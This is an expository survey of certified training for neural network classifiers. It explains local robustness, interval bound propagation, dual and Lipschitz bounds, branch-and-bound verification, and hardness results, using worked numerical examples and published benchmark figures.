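# Certified training of classifiers when the training signal is an imperfect proxy

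## What a classifier is trained on and what a certificate says about it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph to a type of traffic sign, or a file to "malware" or "harmless". Modern classifiers learn their decision rule from labelled examples. A training procedure adjusts the parameters of a neural network, often millions of numbers, until a quantity called the loss is low on those examples. The loss is a proxy for what users want from the classifier, and a network can achieve a low loss while doing badly at the task.

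Certification is meant to remove the need to trust the proxy by checking the result separately. In the narrow sense, a certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained network has a precisely stated property, and certified training produces networks for which such proofs succeed. In the wider sense used by aviation regulators, certification also covers the data and the development process. People in the field share the definitions below but disagree about where the proof or check belongs: inside the training loss, in a separate program that runs after training, across the whole development process, or in statistical tests of the finished product.

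### How an input becomes a class

A network takes in a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels supplies 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b and then, except in the last layer, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from a network with a single input that computes max(0, 2x + 1). Networks for real tasks repeat the same two steps, a weighted sum plus a bias and then a non-linear function, many times.

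The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

The most common training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. With two classes, it depends only on the margin z by which the labelled class outscores the other, and it equals log(1 + e^(−z)). A margin of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 67% and a loss of 0.40. At a margin of zero the loss is 0.69, and it keeps rising as the margin becomes negative and the prediction becomes wrong. Training repeatedly computes how a small change in each parameter would change the average loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

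Classifiers are trained on labels and a loss because, as Albarghouthi explains, the goal itself has no mathematical definition. Albarghouthi contrasts this with the factorial function, whose mathematical definition allowed Alan Turing to prove in 1949 that a small program computed it correctly. Recognising a cat in a picture has no such definition, which is why people use deep learning for tasks like it. Instead, someone labels what each example shows, and the loss measures how far the network disagrees with the labels.

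### Where the training signal and the goal come apart

Even with perfect labels, training uses a smooth loss in place of the number of errors, because the error count mostly stays flat under tiny changes in the parameters and then jumps. The loss and the error count can rank networks differently. For example, consider two networks that each sort the same ten inputs into two classes. Network A classifies all ten correctly, each by a margin of only 0.1, for an average loss of 0.64. Network B classifies nine correctly with a margin of 3 and gets the tenth wrong with a margin of −1, for an average loss of 0.18. B has a much lower loss than A even though it makes one error and A makes none.

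The labels can also be wrong. If an annotator has marked a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the loss on that image falls as the network learns to repeat the mistake, and any check that relies on the same labels will treat the mistake as correct.

Developers train networks on finite datasets and expect them to work on unseen inputs, yet minor changes to an input may produce wrong outputs (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). The standard safeguard is a held-out test set of examples not used in training. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) objects to relying on such tests, citing Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing software can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none.

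This kind of verification can address part of this last gap by checking a whole region of inputs around a tested input instead of that input alone. It does not cover inputs far from every tested one, and it does not check whether the labels are correct.

### Local robustness and worst-case loss

Let x be an input with label y, and let f_j(x) be the network's score for class j. The allowed changes form a region around x. In most of the literature on certified training, this region is a box, meaning that each number in the input may change by at most epsilon.

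B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every entry i }

For images, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, researchers often set epsilon to 2/255 or 8/255 of the full range, a change of two or eight steps per value. The margin at a changed input x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among its rivals:

z(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x′)

The network is *locally robust* at x if z(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x, ε), meaning that no allowed change to x takes the prediction away from the correct class. This holds exactly when the smallest margin in the box is positive.

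The *worst-case loss* carries the same idea over to training:

L_worst(x, y) = max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), y)

For two classes and cross-entropy, the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the smallest margin. Local robustness therefore holds exactly when the worst-case loss is below log 2, about 0.69. With more classes, a worst-case loss below log 2 still guarantees robustness, because a class with more than half the probability must have the highest score, but a network can also be robust when the loss is log 2 or higher.

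### An attack bounds the loss from below, a relaxation from above

Nobody can try every point of a box in 3,072 dimensions. Two kinds of approximation are available, and they err in opposite directions.

An attack searches for a damaging input. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the box, follows the slope of the loss uphill and moves back to the edge whenever a step leaves the box. The loss at its endpoint, x_adv, is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since the maximum over the box is at least the loss at any point in it. Adversarial training minimises the loss at x_adv, which can understate the worst case. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of a handwritten eight on which an attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the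 prediction. Exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify the digit as a two.

A relaxation takes the other route. It replaces the complicated set of scores that the network can produce on the box by a larger set with a simpler shape, and finds the worst case in the larger set. Whatever is true of every point in the larger set is true of the real one. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, spells out how this becomes a loss. For each rival class, compute a number that the correct class's lead over it can never fall below, and then evaluate the loss as if all those minimal leads occurred together. No single input need produce them together. But cross-entropy grows when rival scores grow, and it does not change when all scores shift by the same amount, so the result can only be too high:

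L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ L_worst(x, y) ≤ L(relaxation)

The right-hand value is a *sound bound*, meaning that it never understates the worst-case loss. The left-hand value is an *unsound estimate*, which can disprove robustness when it comes from an input that the network gets wrong, but can never prove robustness.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a fixed, trained network. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A verifier that computes one relaxation and stops is sound but incomplete. If its lower bound on the margin is positive, the property is proven, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the relaxation may be too loose. Verifiers can therefore return three answers: proven, refuted (with a counterexample) and unknown.

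### The interval rule

The cheapest relaxation in common use is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron from layer to layer. Suppose that the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and radius r, both vectors. After multiplication by W and addition of b, the outputs lie in the box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The radius follows from asking how far one output can stray from its centre. It strays furthest when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum in the same direction, and then input j contributes its radius times the size of its weight. Centre minus radius and centre plus radius give the two limits. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits after the activation, and the next layer starts from there. Gowal and colleagues put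 the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network, cheap enough to repeat at every training step.

The limits are exact for a single neuron in the first layer. They become loose beyond that because the rule treats the neurons' extremes as if they could occur together, even though all the neurons respond to the same input.

### A worked example

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this. Let the margin of the correct class be

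z(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.8) + 0.5

for x in [−1, 1], that is, for an original input of 0 and an epsilon of 1. Between −1 and −0.8 only the first ReLU is active, and z rises from 0.5 to 0.7. From −0.8 onwards both are active, their slopes cancel, and z stays at 0.7. The true minimum is 0.5, at x = −1. The network is locally robust, with a worst-case loss of 0.47.

A gradient attack that starts at the original input cannot move, because the margin is flat there. It returns a margin of 0.7, a loss of 0.40. A random restart lands in the sloping region one time in ten, and from there the attack descends to x = −1 and finds a margin of 0.5. This is the true minimum, but the attack gives no reason to believe that no lower margin exists.

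Interval bounds are valid here but too loose to be useful. The input box has centre 0 and radius 1. The first neuron has centre 1 and radius 1, so its interval is [0, 2]. The second has centre 0.8 and radius 1, so its interval is [−0.2, 1.8], which ReLU turns into [0, 1.8]. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −1.3. No input reaches this margin, because it would require x = −1 for the first neuron and x = 1 for the second. The corresponding bound on the loss is 1.54, far above the 0.69 threshold for a proof.

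Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller parts, on which the bounds are usually tighter. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier complete verifiers are special cases of this method. The program keeps a list of parts, which at first contains only the whole box. It takes a part from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin there. If the bound is positive, the part is safe and drops off the list. If a search finds a point with a negative margin, the program stops and returns that point as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the part and continues. When the list is empty, the whole box is safe.

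Here one split is enough, on the second ReLU, the only neuron whose phase the intervals leave open.

- If x + 0.8 ≤ 0, then x lies in [−1, −0.8] and the second ReLU outputs zero. The first lies in [0, 0.2], so z is at least 0.5.
- If x + 0.8 ≥ 0, then both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged, and z = (x + 1) − (x + 0.8) + 0.5 = 0.7.

Both values are positive, which proves robustness. On the second branch, the verifier must keep the expressions in x so that they can cancel. Plain intervals on that branch still give 0.2 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −1.1.

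A tighter relaxation would have made the split unnecessary. Bunel and colleagues describe one that encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For the second neuron, whose input runs from −0.2 to 1.8, the upper line is 0.9(x + 1). The margin is then at least (x + 1) − 0.9(x + 1) + 0.5 = 0.1(x + 1) + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. This trade-off between more work on each bound and more splits comes up constantly in verification.

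### Why exact verification is hard

Splitting on ReLUs always produces an answer eventually, because once every neuron has a fixed phase, the network is linear on that part of the input region and linear programming finds its exact minimum there. However, k undecided neurons can require up to 2^k parts, one for each combination of phases.

No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because exact verification is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves the hardness result by encoding 3SAT in a ReLU network, and repairs some flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Each variable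 becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and the network adds up ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) over all the variables. Each variable's contribution reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, the network subtracts ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms and a negated variable counts as 1 − x. This penalty is zero when the clause is true. The output can then reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

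The inputs in this construction fill a box with centre ½ and radius ½, so the question "does the output stay below n/2 everywhere in the box?" has the same form as a robustness query. The construction needs only one hidden layer and one output. Froese and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that, under a standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are, essentially no exact algorithm can do better in the worst case than enumerating all the linear pieces of a network by brute force. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

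Worst-case theorems do not settle how a particular trained network will behave, and verifiers handle many practical cases. The benchmarks collected by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* range from an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which have a more complicated architecture, are a better guide to the difficulty because their designers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, judge that challenging properties often still cannot be verified within reasonable computing budgets. This difficulty is the practical argument for training networks to be easier to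 verify.

### What a certificate covers

An instance in the VNN-COMP competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a certificate has the same narrow scope. It concerns one fixed set of parameters. Retrain the network, even slightly, and the proof no longer applies. (The proof also depends on the verifier being free of faults.)

A certificate covers only one region of inputs. A proof for the box around one photograph does not cover the box around the next, which needs its own proof. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that local robustness cannot express *global* robustness, which compares the network's outputs on pairs of inputs and has no single reference input.

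A certificate also covers only one *specification*, the exact property that the verifier checked, and leaves other properties unproven. For example, Collins Aerospace contributed a network to the competition that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, with separate instances for robustness, for monotonicity (the estimate must move the right way when a reading worsens) and for staying within an expected range.

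Researchers evaluate a classifier by counting certificates over a test set. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proven locally robust. If the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input counts as not robust. Gowal and colleagues, for example, allowed ten minutes per image for exact verification, then tried a relaxation, and treated every image that was still undecided as vulnerable. The true share of test inputs that are classified correctly and robustly is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the share still classified correctly under attack. Extending either figure to future inputs requires a statistical argument.

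The definition of local robustness used so far includes the label y, which is not available once a classifier is in operation. A verifier can still run on a new input, but it has to use the weaker definition in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which requires only that the predicted class stay the same within the region. A proof of this shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that has learned to classify a certain kind of stop sign as a speed limit sign may do so with a valid certificate every time. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly stable at every epsilon, yet Gowal and colleagues note that its verified error rate on the thousand classes of ImageNet would be 99.9%.

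## The view that training should minimise a proven bound

One family of methods trains the classifier to minimise a proven upper bound on its worst-case loss. Each training step computes this bound for the current examples and updates the parameters to lower it.

The main argument for minimising a proven bound is that a low training loss then becomes evidence of robustness. If the bound on the worst-case cross-entropy at an input is below log 2, the network is provably robust at that input. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the average bound over a set of inputs is B, at most a share B/log 2 of them can lack a proof. A finished network with an average bound of 0.069 on its training set is therefore provably robust on at least 90% of that set, taking the labels as given. A low loss under attack does not prove this, because the attack may have missed the worst input.

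An ordinary loss is a still weaker guide to provable robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks with plain cross-entropy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their random seed, and training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4%. A leading verifier was then run for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images proved robust at an epsilon of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The experiment was small and none of the networks was trained on a bound, but it suggests that under ordinary training, provability depends largely on the random seed.

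The other argument is that a bound fast enough to compute at every training step is also fast enough to compute for every input in operation. A verifier that needs ten minutes per image could not do this for a live camera. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes one use for such a bound. When an unlabelled input arrives, the system computes the bound for the predicted class. If the bound proves that no change within epsilon would alter the prediction, the input cannot be a correctly classified input that someone altered, within epsilon, to cause an error. The system flags all other inputs, which include some harmless ones and every successful attack within epsilon.

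### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Wong and Kolter enclose each undecided ReLU in a triangle. If its input t lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, its output must be at least 0, at least t, and at most u(t − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends. Replacing every ReLU this way turns finding the smallest lead of the correct class over a rival into a linear program. Standard solvers can handle one such program, but training would need to solve one for every image and every rival class at every step.

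Wong and Kolter use duality to avoid the solver. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any admissible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if it is not optimal. They show that the dual of this program has the form of a neural network, almost identical to the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training.

1. Start at the output with the lead to be bounded, f_y − f_j.
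2. Go back through the weights to find the coefficient with which each neuron enters this lead.
3. Set the coefficient to zero if the neuron is always off and keep it if the neuron is always on. If the neuron is undecided, multiply it by u/(u − l). Where an undecided neuron's coefficient is negative, also subtract a constant for the gap between the upper line and the origin.
4. Repeat until the input. The result is a linear function of x, and its minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus epsilon times the sum of its coefficients' sizes.

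For the earlier two-neuron example, with margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.8) + 0.5, this calculation gives the same straight-line bound as before. It therefore gives the exact minimum of 0.5, whereas plain intervals gave a lower bound of −1.3.

Step 3 requires the limits l and u of every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute them by applying the same procedure layer by layer. This takes most of the computation, because it requires one pass for each number in the input and one for each undecided neuron. Their MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

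Putting the bounds for all rival classes into the cross-entropy gives a loss that is never lower than the worst-case loss. At an epsilon of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the trained network misclassified 1.80% of unmodified test images, and its error under any allowed change was provably at most 5.82%. The best attack raised the error to 4.11%. When Wong and Kolter trained the same architecture in the ordinary way, the attack raised the error to 81.68%.

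### Training on intervals

Gowal and colleagues went back to the much cheaper interval rule. For each example, Gowal and colleagues pass the box through the network and build a set of worst-case scores, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every rival its upper limit. They make one refinement at the last layer. The program first subtracts the correct class's weights from the rival's, so that whatever the two scores share cancels before the intervals can inflate it. The training loss is

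κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores, y).

The first term rewards accuracy on unmodified inputs and the second rewards provable robustness. Neither term can be negative, so the second loss, which is the proven bound, is at most the total loss divided by 1 − κ. With κ = ½, the bound is at most twice the total loss.

This loss is hard to minimise from the start of training, so Gowal and colleagues used a schedule. Epsilon begins at zero, where the two terms are identical, and rises slowly to its target while κ falls from 1 to ½. The network first learns to classify single inputs and then gradually has to classify whole boxes. In their tests, the gradual rise in epsilon was necessary. They also found that training at a larger epsilon than the one used for testing can help. Their best MNIST network for a test epsilon of 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

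On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method, sped up with random projections, took two minutes.

It may seem strange that minimising such a loose bound works at all. The reason is that the network can change until the bound is no longer loose. The example network shows how. On [−1, 1], its margin equals

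0.7 − ReLU(−x − 0.8).

The input to this single neuron runs from −1.8 to 0.2, its output from 0 to 0.2, and the margin from 0.5 to 0.7. The function has not changed, but the interval bounds are now exact because the new version does not rely on two large terms cancelling, which intervals cannot represent.

Gowal and colleagues measured the same effect on real networks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used intervals alone to prove an error of at most 68.44% at an epsilon of 8/255. Their exact solver, which needs far more computation, lowered this only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the solver made a larger difference, lowering the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%, so the claim that intervals suffice holds much better at the larger epsilon.

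CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, lies between the dual bound and pure intervals. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as using intervals for the hidden neurons and straight-line bounds, like those of the earlier verification method CROWN, only for the output. This avoids the repeated passes that make Wong and Kolter's method slow. On the example network it still gives the exact margin of 0.5, because there is only one hidden layer. As epsilon rises, a second weight, β, shifts training from this bound to pure intervals. Training ends on the looser of the two bounds, which fits a wider finding that looser bounds often work better for training.

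### A second network that supplies the proof

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, use a different dual. Finding the worst case means maximising a rival's lead over the correct class, subject to the condition that each layer's output x_{k+1} really equals h_k(x_k), the result of applying that layer to the previous one. Their relaxation drops these conditions, keeps only the interval limits on each layer, and adds a term to the quantity being maximised:

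λ_k · (x_{k+1} − h_k(x_k)), summed over all layers.

Each of these terms is zero for activations that the network can produce. Those activations are still among the candidates, with their true value, so the maximum can never be lower than the real worst case. This holds for any choice of the multipliers λ, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.

Any value of λ gives a valid bound, so a neural network can supply λ, and the proof holds even if that network has learned poorly. Dvijotham and colleagues train two networks together. The predictor classifies the input, and the verifier takes the predictor's activations and the label and outputs λ. The joint loss is (1 − κ) times the ordinary loss plus κ times log(1 + ζ), where ζ is the bound on the rival class's lead over the correct class. Here κ weights the bound, the reverse of its role in interval training.

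The method was much faster. It matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result after six minutes of training, on a slightly faster graphics card, and came close to its best bound with 15 milliseconds per test image. The gain in tightness was smaller. The baseline is a verifier network that always outputs λ = 0, which gives plain interval bounds. When training used the bound alone, this baseline proved an error of at most 5.00% on MNIST, against 4.44% for the best learned version. On CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 0.03, the figures were 72.21% and 70.79%.

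### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network can also be designed to be easy to certify. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a linear layer's is the operator norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The product of the layers' norms is therefore a valid K for the whole network.

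The certificate follows in two lines. If the input moves by at most epsilon in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the vector of scores moves by at most Kε. The lead of one class over another is a difference of two scores, so it can change by at most √2 · Kε. The prediction is therefore robust whenever

z(x) > √2 · K · ε,

where z(x) is the margin at the unmodified input. Once K is known, the test costs one ordinary pass and one comparison. For training, adding √2 · Kε to every rival's score gives a sound bound on the worst-case loss.

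It is hard to keep K small without making the scores too flat to separate the classes. Wong and Kolter cite Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, as an early attempt. Their training adds a penalty on the operator norms to reduce how much the network stretches distances. A penalty alone does not guarantee a bound on the norms, so a certificate needs either a hard limit on them or a sound calculation of their values after training.

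Layer-by-layer products can also be very loose. In the original example network, each of the two layers has norm √2, which gives K = 2, although the true slope never exceeds 1. The margin is a single output, so the √2 in the test drops out, and the bound allows the margin of 0.7 at the centre to fall to 0.7 − 2 = −1.3, as low as with intervals. Wong and Kolter report that layerwise bounds are typically worse than theirs by many orders of magnitude. Their networks were not designed to keep K small, so the comparison does not show how well a network performs when K is small from the start.

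The test also suits Euclidean distance better than boxes. A box with an epsilon of 8/255 around an image of 3,072 numbers has corners at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the centre, so even with K = 1, the margin would have to exceed 2.46 for the test to certify the whole box.

### The price in standard accuracy

Bound training favours networks whose bounds are tight, whether or not they classify well. An interval's radius grows with the absolute size of the weights, so training favours small weights and avoids large terms that cancel. Sometimes, as in the rewritten example, this does not reduce accuracy, but on real images it has raised error rates considerably. The table shows error rates on unmodified test images after ordinary training and after bound training, along with the proven upper bound on the error rate under any allowed change to the images.

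| Dataset and epsilon | Method | Ordinary training | Bound training | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.07% | 1.80% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 9.36% | 21.73% | 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Dvijotham and colleagues | 26.27% | 51.36% | 73.33% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 48.84% | 84.04% | 93.87% |

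These are early results with networks that were weak even by the standards of their time. The ImageNet row is still informative because Gowal and colleagues also ran adversarial training there, so the accuracy lost to training for robustness can be separated from the accuracy lost to making robustness provable. The adversarially trained network had an error of 51.52% on unmodified images, less than three points above ordinary training. Most of the interval-trained network's loss in accuracy therefore came from training for a tight bound. It also did worse under attack, with an error of 90.88% against 70.03% for the adversarially trained network. Its advantage was a proof of robustness for about 6% of the images, where the adversarially trained network had none.

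A defender of bound training can reply that unproven robustness has little value if a stronger attack may remove it. This argument is persuasive on MNIST, where obtaining the proof lowers accuracy by less than one point. It is much weaker on ImageNet, where the resulting classifier is wrong five times out of six and few users would accept it.

### What the theorems rule out

Whether this drawback is unavoidable is partly a mathematical question. The rewritten example was easy because its margin only rises from left to right. A function with a peak is harder. For example, a network might compute f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is 1 − |x|, and predict the positive class when f is above zero. The prediction at 0 is robust for every ε below 1. Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to equal ε at once, so their lower limit is 1 − 2ε, and the proof fails once ε reaches ½.

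Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that no choice of weights repairs this completely. They label the points −2, 0 and 2 as −1, +1 and −1, and show that no feed-forward ReLU network, of any size, lets interval analysis prove the correct sign on every box of radius below 1 around each point. Suppose that one did. It would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would equal zero at both −1 and 1. Their central theorem states that when a network takes the same value at several inputs, interval analysis already includes that value for some box strictly inside the smallest box containing those inputs. The computed outputs for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 must then include zero, so interval analysis cannot prove that the network is positive there, even though it is.

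The words "every box of radius below 1" carry much of the weight, because they require the certified regions to extend until they touch. If a radius of 0.9 is enough, two neurons suffice:

f(x) = 1 − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 · ReLU(−x − 0.9).

On [−0.9, 0.9] both neurons are off, and the interval output is exactly 1. On [1.1, 2.9] the first neuron's term lies between 2 and 20 and the other neuron is off, so the output is at most −1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−2.9, −1.1]. This design works for any radius below 1, but it needs ever larger weights as the radius approaches 1.

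For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result that does not need touching regions. They place points two units apart with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly −1 or +1 at each. Some one-hidden-layer networks classify such points robustly, but for any radius α between 0 and 1, intervals cannot prove any of them robust on 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up), which is nine or more at a radius of ½. Each time the output changes direction, the network needs more neurons, and these widen the intervals at all the points beyond.

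This second limit does not apply to deeper networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) restates a 2020 theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any error δ above zero, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds that are correct to within δ on every box. So if a continuous classifier keeps a positive margin over all the required boxes, there is a network for which plain intervals can prove a positive margin. The theorem does not guarantee that this network is small or that training will find it.

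Baader and colleagues then show that tighter relaxations can give exact bounds on every box for more of the functions that have one input and are made of straight pieces. Intervals can be exact for every such function that only rises or only falls, but not for all convex (bowl-shaped) ones such as |x|. The triangle relaxation that Wong and Kolter use can be exact for both kinds. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be exact for all one-input functions made of straight pieces.

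With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for a function as simple as the larger of two numbers. The natural network for this function is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper bound is y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for this function avoids the problem. The same limitation applies to every relaxation that handles one neuron at a time.

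Mirman and colleagues offer their result as a partial explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2021, the best certified accuracy was about 60%, while the best standard accuracy was above 95%. The theorems support this explanation only in part. They rule out perfect bounds, or certified regions with no space between them, but the 2020 theorem shows that bounds can come arbitrarily close to perfect. None of them limits the certified accuracy possible on a real dataset. The size of the networks required and the difficulty of training them are more likely obstacles, and the theorems establish little about either.

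### The case for returning to cheap proofs

Much later work has moved away from proofs that take little computing, towards networks that need long verification runs after training. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research on interval-based training should reverse this trend, because fair comparisons already need so much computing that only well-equipped groups can take part, and longer time limits mainly add a few more certified images. They would prefer researchers to improve what can be proved about a network with little computing.

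Besides this argument about research priorities, there is a practical one. Certification that takes many minutes of search per image can measure accuracy on a test set, but it is too slow to certify each new input in deployment, which was one of the original reasons for training on a bound. Kaulen and colleagues support their case by observing that on CIFAR-10 a limit of 100 seconds per image gave the same comparison between methods as a limit of 1,000. This is a good reason to shorten the runs, but weaker support for relying on the fastest proofs, since 100 seconds is still several thousand times the 15 milliseconds that Dvijotham and colleagues needed on MNIST.

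## The view that training may use an unproven estimate if a sound verifier checks the result

Other researchers train with a loss that isn't sound and use a sound verifier to prove the result. The verifier works on fixed weights, so its proof holds however training arrived at them, just as substitution confirms a root of an equation even if the root was a lucky guess. On this view, only the final check has to be sound. The loss only has to steer training towards networks that pass the check, and it may understate the worst case if more inputs end up certified.

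Training on an unproven estimate is attractive because sound bounds cause problems in training. Loose bounds, such as intervals, reduce accuracy. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) report that the least precise bounds have nevertheless given the highest certified accuracy, even though tighter bounds should reduce accuracy less. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that precise bounds create. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call training with sound bounds sound certified training, and training with unproven estimates unsound certified training. They add that networks from unsound training can be harder to certify, but that recent advances in verifiers have made certifying them practical.

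The drawback is that a low average loss no longer proves that most of the training set is robust, so all the evidence of robustness has to come from the verifier, which must itself be free of faults.

### Intervals on a small box

Müller and colleagues call their method SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). For each training example, it uses an attack to choose a small part of the allowed region, then applies the interval rule to that part.

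1. Run a projected gradient attack in the box of radius ε around x and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Set a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack point to the nearest point x′ in the box of radius ε − τ around x. The box of radius τ around x′ then lies entirely inside the allowed region.
4. Pass this small box through the network with the interval rule and compute the cross-entropy at the worst-case scores, as in interval training.

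The result is a sound bound for the small box but not for the rest of the region. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

In the earlier example, the margin z(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.8) + 0.5 on [−1, 1] has a true minimum of 0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.474. Let λ = 0.1. If a restart leads the attack to x = −1, step 3 moves the point to −0.9 and the small box is [−1, −0.8]. The second neuron is off there, so interval bounds give the exact minimum of 0.5. If the attack is stuck at x = 0, the small box is [−0.1, 0.1]. The first neuron's output then lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second's in [0.7, 0.9], so the lower bound on the margin is again 0.5, this time by coincidence. With λ = 0.05, the stuck attack would give a bound of 0.6 and a loss of 0.437, below the true worst case.

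Shrinking the box reduces the interval error more than proportionally. If a ReLU neuron's input interval is centred at −1, a radius of 0.5 keeps the neuron off, and its output interval has zero width. With a radius of 2, the input can reach 1, and the output interval is [0, 1]. Müller and colleagues prove that whenever negative centres outnumber positive ones, the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows faster than linearly with the input radius. They found that trained networks have more inactive than active ReLUs. Most of the linear layers they measured also widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, which compounds from layer to layer.

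One experiment in the paper directly supports the division between training and checking. Müller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and ran three verifiers of increasing precision on each. At λ = 1, the three gave almost the same certified accuracy. As λ fell, the accuracy certified with plain intervals dropped quickly, even though intervals were part of the training loss. The accuracy certified with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB rose at first, because the networks classified better, and then fell as they became too hard to verify. A developer therefore needs a strong verifier to certify the extra inputs.

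### Intervals first, then an attack

SABR restricts the input region and then uses intervals throughout the network. TAPS, by Mao and colleagues, keeps the whole region but splits the network in two. It uses intervals to propagate the input box through the first part, which gives a box of possible activations at the split. An attack then searches that box for the activations that produce the worst output from the second part. The intervals overstate the worst case, the attack may understate it, and the two errors partly cancel.

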